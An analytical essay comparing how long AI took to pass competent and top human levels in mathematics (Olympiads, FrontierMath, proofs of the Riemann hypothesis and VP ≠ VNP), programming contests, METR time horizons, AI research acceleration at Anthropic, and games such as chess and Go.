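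Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that the Chinese company's winning model was the lightest in its family. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* also covers Huawei's perfect score. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the 666 contestants had finished. It adds that RedNote said its model worked without human help and the organisers received its solutions for grading. Outside the official process, the investor Deedy Das tried the same problems on four other leading models and reported 42 points for each.

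The maximum IMO score is 42, so the contest cannot measure how far AI has moved ahead of people. Contestants are also under 20, and the IMO does not test whether someone can work on one problem for years.

### Answers that a computer can check

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends in several measures of AI ability, including an index built from mathematics tests. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, jumped ahead of earlier models and then improved two to three times as fast. Developers made several changes over the same few months, so the trends cannot show how much each one contributed.

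One change was reinforcement learning on problems with known answers:

1. The model writes many different solutions to a problem.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one.
3. Training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of working that led to correct answers.
4. The process repeats over a large number of problems.

The AI does not need solutions written by people, so it can learn methods that people did not show it, much as AlphaGo Zero did in Go. It also learns to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, so developers can usefully apply more computation to a hard problem by letting it reason for longer.

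They can also run many attempts in parallel. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and 99% with 500. Repeated attempts help less in practice because a model may miss the same idea every time. They also require a way to identify the correct attempt, which is difficult when the result is a long proof.

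Lean, a programming language for mathematics, solves that problem. Its users write each step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results. AlphaProof learned from its own attempts at proofs by using Lean to check which ones had worked.

Translating ordinary proofs into Lean used to take people years. In January 2025, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI could not yet translate well-written proofs but should be able to in the "near future" (*Our Days Are Numbered*, Computational Complexity). By September 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude had translated the 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Udinmwen, *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, 2026).

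### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, tests mathematics well beyond school contests. Its main set has 300 unpublished questions in three tiers, ranging from late undergraduate work to problems that Fields Medal winners find challenging. Each question has a definite answer, so a program can grade it.

To see how people would do, Epoch AI held a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025. About 40 outstanding undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same questions.

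| Entrant | Share of questions solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini | 22% |
| All teams combined (at least one team solved it) | 35% |

The model beat the average team by less than one question. It solved five questions, each of which at least one team also solved. This is good evidence that AI had reached the level of a small group of strong students and experts working under time pressure, but the level of the best humans is harder to determine. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, so the average understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined score gives people eight chances at each question and the model only one.

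Epoch AI also chose questions that suited the participants, so the 23 were not typical of the full set. After adjusting for difficulty, it estimated that people would score between 30% and 52% on all 300. The same adjustment gives o4-mini 37%, almost twice its actual score of 19%. If the adjustment inflates the human scores by the same factor, the human range falls to about 15% to 27%. More time would raise the human scores, since people typically gain more than AI from extra hours.

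In July 2025 the best AI scored about 5% on Tier 4, a separate set of research-level questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and answered the last question that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated.

Tier 4 has no comparable human baseline, so these scores show how fast AI improved but not when it passed people. A specialist given weeks might solve the questions in one field, but probably nobody could solve nearly all the Tier 4 questions, because they span so many fields. The questions also require an answer, which a model can sometimes reach without a proof.

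### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and extends to complex numbers. The hypothesis places all the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood set of "trivial" ones, on a single line, where the real part of *s* is ½. This gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value.

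Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had worked on with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release contained Lean code and a four-page note, but no paper. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

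No person could read 17 million lines, so other mathematicians checked the proof by computer. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- **The statement is right.** It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that added it, well before the proof existed, so Claude could not have proved an easier statement of its own.
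- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and got the same file.
- **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- **Every step is valid.** Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check of all 175,187 files. The check also covered Alpöge and Claude's proof of the hypothesis for a wider family of functions. On 25 November, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

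Mathematicians know that the proof is correct but do not yet fully understand why it works. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with help from three AI models, still takes the proof's main inequality from the Lean code rather than deriving it in ordinary mathematical language.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, they are

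determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

For a table with 20 rows and 20 columns, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of about 2.4 billion billion terms. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using additions and multiplications.

Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps for an *n*-by-*n* table must grow at least as fast as 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)), for some constant *c*. An efficient method would take at most about *n*^*k* steps, or 2^(*k* log *n*), for some fixed *k*. No efficient method exists, because (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any constant multiple of log *n*.

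People contributed much less to this proof than to the Riemann proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. Lean verified the result. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

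The method surprised specialists. Since the early 2000s, a well-known research programme had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant using advanced geometry. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses almost none of it. Part of the proof uses diagonalisation, an old technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

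### The case that AI is clearly superhuman

Many of the best mathematicians had tried these problems, and no living person had solved them. A program that solves them has achieved a stronger result than one that matches experts on a test.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the first solution of a "somewhat famous" problem by a language model to May 2026, exactly six months before the Riemann proof. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In October the company released 706 significant results at once.

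Some of this work needed hardly any human guidance. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a fast new method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, researchers had wanted a method this fast, and Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on the problem. The three researchers who published the method credited AI with all the main ideas and said they had checked and simplified its work.

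Well-informed people did not expect such rapid progress. Williams reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as the date for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

### Human help and a rival proof

Because Alpöge guided Claude, the Riemann proof does not show what Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to produce the Navier–Stokes solution, but it also built on earlier human research, as Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on a rival solution, which built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started (Computational Complexity, 2026). In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced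 a stronger result than OpenAI's.

These are good reasons to credit people with part of both results, but they matter less to the overall case because VP ≠ VNP and the network method needed so little human help.

A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared work on a proof with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, and they are still checking the 900-page draft. If it is right, Claude's proof would be much weaker evidence that AI is far ahead of human mathematicians. Most proposed proofs of the hypothesis have been wrong, so the draft is weak evidence until others have checked it.

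Reported results are also selected, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list those the models tried and failed to solve. In a fair contest, people and AI would get the same list of open problems, chosen in advance, and the same time to work on them.

### Problems that remain open

The best-known problem still open is P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow writes that he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that the answer is no would have to rule out every possible efficient program, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP does not provide a way to do that. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of research in months, so Fortnow is in effect predicting what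 people could achieve in centuries.

Fortnow has identified a real obstacle, but recent forecasts of this kind have a poor record. People have not been able to solve P versus NP either, so the problem shows that AI has limits, but not that the best mathematicians are ahead of it.

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows those limits more closely. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*, and its rank is the number of independent families of solutions that are whole numbers or fractions. Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Claude then beat the record within days. Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31 in August 2026. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that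 Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, a microchip engineer, had retaken the record with 32.

Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* presented this race as a sign of AI's current limits. The searches had covered roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three of rank at least 32, but all the new records relied on a technique that Elkies introduced in 2006. Neither mathematicians nor AI systems have found a promising way to settle whether ranks can grow without limit.

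The article appeared the day before the Riemann proof, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can produce new ideas in general. It is stronger evidence that AI's ability is uneven. In this search, AI has mostly made a human method much faster, and people working with computers have matched or beaten what AI companies achieved.

### How long the gap lasted

| Measure | Competent-human level | Top-human level | Crossing time | Parity gap |
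|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | By July 2024 (silver) | July 2026 (perfect score) | About 2 years | Cannot be measured above 42 points |
| Research-level test questions | 2025 (average FrontierMath team) | Probably by September 2026 | Under 18 months | Unknown, for lack of a human baseline |
| Proofs of open problems | Before May 2026 | September 2026 (Navier–Stokes) | At least 4 months | About 10 weeks, or at least 3 months |
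| Choosing good questions | No date | No date | Unknown | Unknown |

Proofs have two figures because people disagree over whether AI is clearly superhuman at them. If the November results show that it is, the gap ran from 8 September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, to 20 or 23 November. Otherwise, the gap had lasted three months by early December and had not ended.

The shorter figure is more likely to be right for proving theorems that people have already stated. Experts had failed to prove VP ≠ VNP for 47 years before two companies' models proved it on the same day. But a few months of results cannot show that a lead will last. Counting from the first well-known problem, in May, would also make the gap six months.

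No such estimate is possible for choosing questions. People posed the Riemann hypothesis, VP ≠ VNP and the problem of elliptic-curve ranks, and it can take decades to learn whether a question was worth asking. This kind of judgement has no answer key and is also hard to test in AI research. In March 2026, Tao expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two fields, and that expectation was part of the problem's value. Williams writes that the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether it contains either.

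## Programming and AI research

AI took about three and a half years to go from matching the average entrant in programming contests to outscoring the best student teams. In ordinary software work, AI agents (models that carry out many-step tasks using tools such as a code editor) can now often finish jobs that take a skilled person several hours. They are much weaker at deciding which research is worth doing. Developers already use these agents to build their next models, so programming and AI research is the case most directly relevant to how fast AI could go from human-level to far superhuman in general ability.

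### Programming contests

On the website Codeforces, contestants write short programs to solve puzzles, and a computer tests the programs. In February 2022 DeepMind announced AlphaCode, which ranked in the top 54% of entrants on average across ten past contests. It wrote up to a million programs for each puzzle and discarded the roughly 99% that failed the puzzle's example tests. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved on other inputs and submitted at most ten. The median entrant is a practised amateur, so February 2022 is a reasonable date for AI reaching competent-human level.

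| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode | Top 54% of Codeforces entrants |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Top 15% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | Codeforces rating of 1,673, top 11% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | Rating of 2,727, top 0.2% |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, AtCoder finals | Second to one human |
| September 2025 | OpenAI, ICPC World Finals | 12 of 12 problems; best human team solved 11 |
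| February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | Codeforces rating of 3,455 |

The fastest gains came with the reasoning models of 2024. GPT-4o, released that May, had a rating of 808. Seven months later, o3 reached 2,727.

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gives teams of three students five hours and one computer. In 2025, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental OpenAI model solved the last. Google's entry solved ten, including one that none of the 139 human teams solved. However, only students can enter, so the winners are not necessarily the best programmers alive. The highest human rating on Codeforces is just over 4,000. If the usual Elo formula holds, a program rated 3,455 would finish ahead of a person at that level only about 4% of the time. AI therefore reached top-human level in September 2025 if the standard is the best student teams, and some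 time after February 2026 if it is the best individual.

The Japanese site AtCoder also runs contests in which a perfect answer is out of reach and entrants spend hours improving their programs. In its ten-hour final in July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's entry by about 9.5%. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of AtCoder's regular contests against about 800 people.

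The crossing time was about three and a half years by the ICPC result and at least four by the best Codeforces rating. These results do not give a parity gap, because OpenAI led the best ICPC team by one problem and its 12 out of 12 was the maximum score, so a repeat could not show a larger lead. AI is probably well ahead of every contestant by now, but that is an inference from its later results in mathematics.

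### Time horizons

Contest puzzles are short and come with a complete description of what the program must do. To measure longer work, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* outlines the method:

1. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people.
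2. It has an AI agent attempt all the tasks.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same form as the Elo formula, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's strength:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With METR's typical value for *k*, about 0.87, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.8. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long as its 50% horizon.

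The table gives METR's estimates for software tasks, as reported by Understanding AI and by Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

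The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 succeeded at nearly every task METR had. METR also has few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* argued that sweeping conclusions about AI progress in 2025 relied on just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered then. METR (2026) has since increased the total number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

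A tenfold increase in the horizon is also harder at some points on the scale than at others. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, for AI, 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but difficulty rises steadily with length after that. The rise from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the range where difficulty barely changes. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was therefore harder, yet it took 14 months, compared with 21 for the earlier one.

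In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that performance on tasks a computer can check was still growing exponentially.

### Other kinds of work

Time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated them from nine existing benchmarks, using results up to about mid-2025.

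| Field | Horizon compared with software | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics, science questions | About the same (50 to 200 minutes or more) | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by screen and mouse | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

AI was therefore about two years further behind in operating a computer than in software tasks, and it was improving at the same rate in both. Its weakness was partly due to inaccurate mouse clicks, which occurred in 75% of failures on one test. These figures are now old, and they were rough to begin with because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times.

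Horizons also depend on how strictly someone checks the work. When METR (2025) gave an agent real tasks from open-source projects, its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. By contrast, for software that is easy to test and needs few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that public models in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years, and a much shorter horizon at 90% reliability.

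### The developer trial

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI speeds up developers' work. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

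In a follow-up that began later that year, METR (2026) found that tasks took returning developers about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though both differences could be due to chance. The experiment had also become harder to run. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, some developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to measure. METR concluded that AI was probably helping more than in early 2025, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much more.

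The 2025 result no longer describes current models, but it remains the best evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Even after finishing the work, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of almost 40 percentage points. METR (2026) cited this difficulty when it criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. METR also said that the survey was small and that its questions were leading or imprecise.

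### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, gives a much more direct estimate. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

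Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from these figures that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast,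 and they base much shorter forecasts on that estimate.

There are several reasons for doubt.

- **Other companies' models show less.** With every developer's models included, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.
- **The result depends on unreleased models.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who accepts METR's conclusion, notes that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.
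- **The comparison period is mixed.** It starts before the faster-improving reasoning models that Epoch AI studied. Some of the acceleration may have happened when developers switched to them, before AI was doing much research. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.
- **Most of the evidence is secret.** Anthropic removed a majority of what METR found most informative, including the grounds for the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it.

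Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording hid this. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

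A doubling therefore looks more likely than not, but the public evidence alone would support a factor as low as 1.4. That evidence also gives little indication of how much of the increase AI caused.

### What a doubling would require

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

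1. Models improve because developers use more computing power for training and because they find better methods. AI has sped up only the search for methods. If better methods normally account for between half and two-thirds of progress, that search must now be going 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding methods takes experiments as well as labour, and experiments need computers. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must get through roughly the square of the speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts this at four to nine times as much work.
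3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to support the result, but such reports deserve little weight given the developer trial. They have also exceeded outside estimates before. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) contrasts staff reports of a fourfold gain with an estimate of about 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. The doubling would require a tenfold speed-up, and one could fairly doubt the doubling instead of concluding that Anthropic's researchers sped up that much.

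### Naam's objection

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that agents are far less capable at real research than time horizons suggest. He uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on how often agents complete the tasks that staff give them. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. The ratios rise to 133 and 177 when he uses the benchmark horizon of the best model from any company on 1 September. That horizon is 26.7 hours, so the horizons in the companies' data are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

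EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the share of research tasks that agents completed without human help. The last two rows of the table are a check, made by fitting METR's curve to those shares and using the midpoint of each range as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
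| Tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve through two points is crude, but it gives nearly the same 80% horizon as Naam's. The gap is also large at 50% success. If the 12-hour horizon METR measured in February had doubled every four months, it would have reached 48 hours by October, about 20 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

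Naam's other claim, that real progress is much slower than the forecasts, depends on using the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. That horizon hardly changed between March and October, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the rate on METR's benchmark. The length of research tasks that agents can do has grown about as fast as the benchmarks implied, but agents have not become much more reliable on short tasks.

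The size of the gap depends partly on definitions. The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from the Epoch index, not METR measurements. METR and OpenAI also base task lengths on different people. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code, and in one of its own comparisons such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that OpenAI counts as 20 minutes for its own researcher might therefore count as several hours on METR's scale.

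OpenAI's measure is also strict because it excludes successes that involved human intervention. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), these made up more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, so counting them would more than double the success rate for tasks of that length. An AI classifier judged the results and estimated how long a person would have needed. Its mistakes would blur the difference between short and long tasks, which shortens the 80% horizon in particular. Some requests may also be impossible or badly explained, and an agent that fails one task in five for such reasons has no 80% horizon.

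These differences could explain much of the 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it. A single horizon also hides large variation between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. Naam is right that a 12-hour horizon does not mean an AI can replace a researcher for 12 hours.

His data do not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers people and agents working together. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day. The heaviest users now spend up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Agents that fail half of their long tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are quick to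 spot.

### Research judgement

People at OpenAI still decide what to study and which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

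METR's staff may have undervalued some of the designs, but probably not all of them. Training probably explains much of the weakness. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to try, because success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

### Levels reached

| Kind of work | Competent-human level | Top-human level | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests | February 2022 | September 2025 (student teams), later for the best individual | Not measured |
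| Engineering tasks with a clear goal | Late 2024 for two hours of work, 2026 for about a day | No date | Unknown |
| Open-ended research | Not reached | Not reached | None yet |

The first date for engineering comes from *RE-Bench*, in which Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave 61 experts and several AI agents the same seven AI research problems, each with a score to improve. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents tried new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts but gained less from extra time. The 2026 date is rougher because it relies on a model that completed day-long tasks only about half the time, and because METR timed skilled professionals rather than the best in the field.

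AI research has not reached parity either by Cotra's test, which considers what would happen if either the AI or the humans were removed. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would work at roughly half its present speed without AI. Without its researchers, its agents could still carry out many experiments, but nobody would be there to decide which ones are worth doing.

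## Why some gaps were long and others short

The evidence is enough to measure the parity gap, or at least set an upper limit on it, for six of the 15 tasks below. Those gaps range from about ten weeks to about ten years. A tilde means a date could be off by a year or more, and a question mark means it depends on disputed evidence. "Unmeasured" means nobody has run a test that could settle the question, and "open" means AI is not yet clearly ahead of the best people.

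| Task | Competent-human level | Top-human level | Clearly superhuman | Superior in deployment | Crossing time | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1968 | 1997 | ~2008 | ~2006 | 29 years | About 10 years |
| Go | 2009 | March 2016 | January 2017 | Not yet | 7 years | 10 months |
| Limit poker | ~1997 | ~2008 | By 2015 | By 2015 | About 10 years | 8 years at most |
| No-limit poker, two players | Unmeasured | After May 2015 | January 2017 | January 2017 | Unmeasured | Under 20 months |
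| StarCraft II | Unmeasured | 2018? | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 21 years from beginner level | Unmeasured |
| Stratego | Unmeasured | 2022? | 2025 | 2025 | Unmeasured | About 3 years at most |
| ImageNet photographs | ~2015 | 2020 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | About 5 years | Unmeasured |
| Telephone calls (Switchboard) | October 2016 | August 2017 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 10 months | Unmeasured |
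| News translation | ~2023 to 2025 | Unmeasured | Not yet | Not yet | Unmeasured | Open |
| Single findings in medical images | 2016 to 2026, by finding | Unmeasured | Not yet | Only with a radiologist | Unmeasured | Open |
| Driving in Waymo's area | ~2020 to 2023 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | Late 2023, against average drivers | Unmeasured | Unmeasured |
| Olympiad problems | July 2024 | July 2026 | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 2 years | Unmeasured |
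| Proofs of open problems | Before May 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026? | November 2026? | At least 4 months | About 10 weeks? |
| Programming contests | February 2022 | September 2025? | Unmeasured | Unmeasured | 3½ years | Unmeasured |
| Open-ended AI research | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Open | Not begun |

### Distance divided by rate

The length of a gap depends on how far AI has to go and how fast it improves:

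parity gap = lead required / rate of improvement

In chess, the top rating on the Swedish list rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, according to AI Impacts. At that average rate of 47 points a year, a 400-point lead takes eight or nine years, but progress was uneven, so the average is a poor guide to the exact year. The estimate also depends on the list. In rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year*, the best engine gained 585 points between 2006 and 2021, or 39 a year, and at that rate the same lead would take about ten years. In the forum thread *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, the step from Stockfish 11 to Stockfish 12 is worth 43 points on one list and 116 on another.

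The same formula works for Go, with the ratings of successive AlphaGo versions.

| Period | Gain in points | Points per year | Time to gain 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 2006 to July 2020 | 656 | 47 | 8½ years |
| AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee, 5 months | 595 | About 1,400 | 3 to 4 months |
| AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, 9½ months | 1,119 | About 1,400 | 3 to 4 months |
| AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero, 9½ months | 327 | About 400 | 1 year |

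The World Economic Forum (2017) put the best human player, Ke Jie, at about 3,700. AlphaGo Lee, at 3,739, was roughly level with him and needed three or four months at that pace to get 400 points ahead. The recorded gap is longer, at ten months, because AlphaGo did not play top professionals in public again until the end of the year. The required lead is the same in chess and Go, so the difference between them comes entirely from the rate of improvement, which was about 30 times higher in Go.

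The formula also explains why the crossing time in chess was so much longer than the parity gap. Mac Hack's rating of 1529 in 1968 was about 1,300 points below Kasparov's peak. Programs covered that distance in 29 years, or about 45 points a year. This is almost exactly the rate after 2006, so the pace did not change much when programs reached human level. Going from competent to best took three times as long as gaining a 400-point lead because the range is three times as wide.

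Outside games, we usually know how fast AI is improving but not how much it must improve to pass the best humans. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of software task AI can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. But nobody has established where the best programmers fall on that scale, so we cannot calculate when AI will pass them. Some researchers measure progress per tenfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) instead of per year, but they also need to know how much improvement is required.

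### Automatic scoring and self-play

In all six tasks with a dated gap, a computer can score the result without human help. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei lists five conditions that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
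- many checks can run at once
- the score closely follows the quality of the solution
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Go meets the first four, and self-play adds an opponent that improves along with the program.

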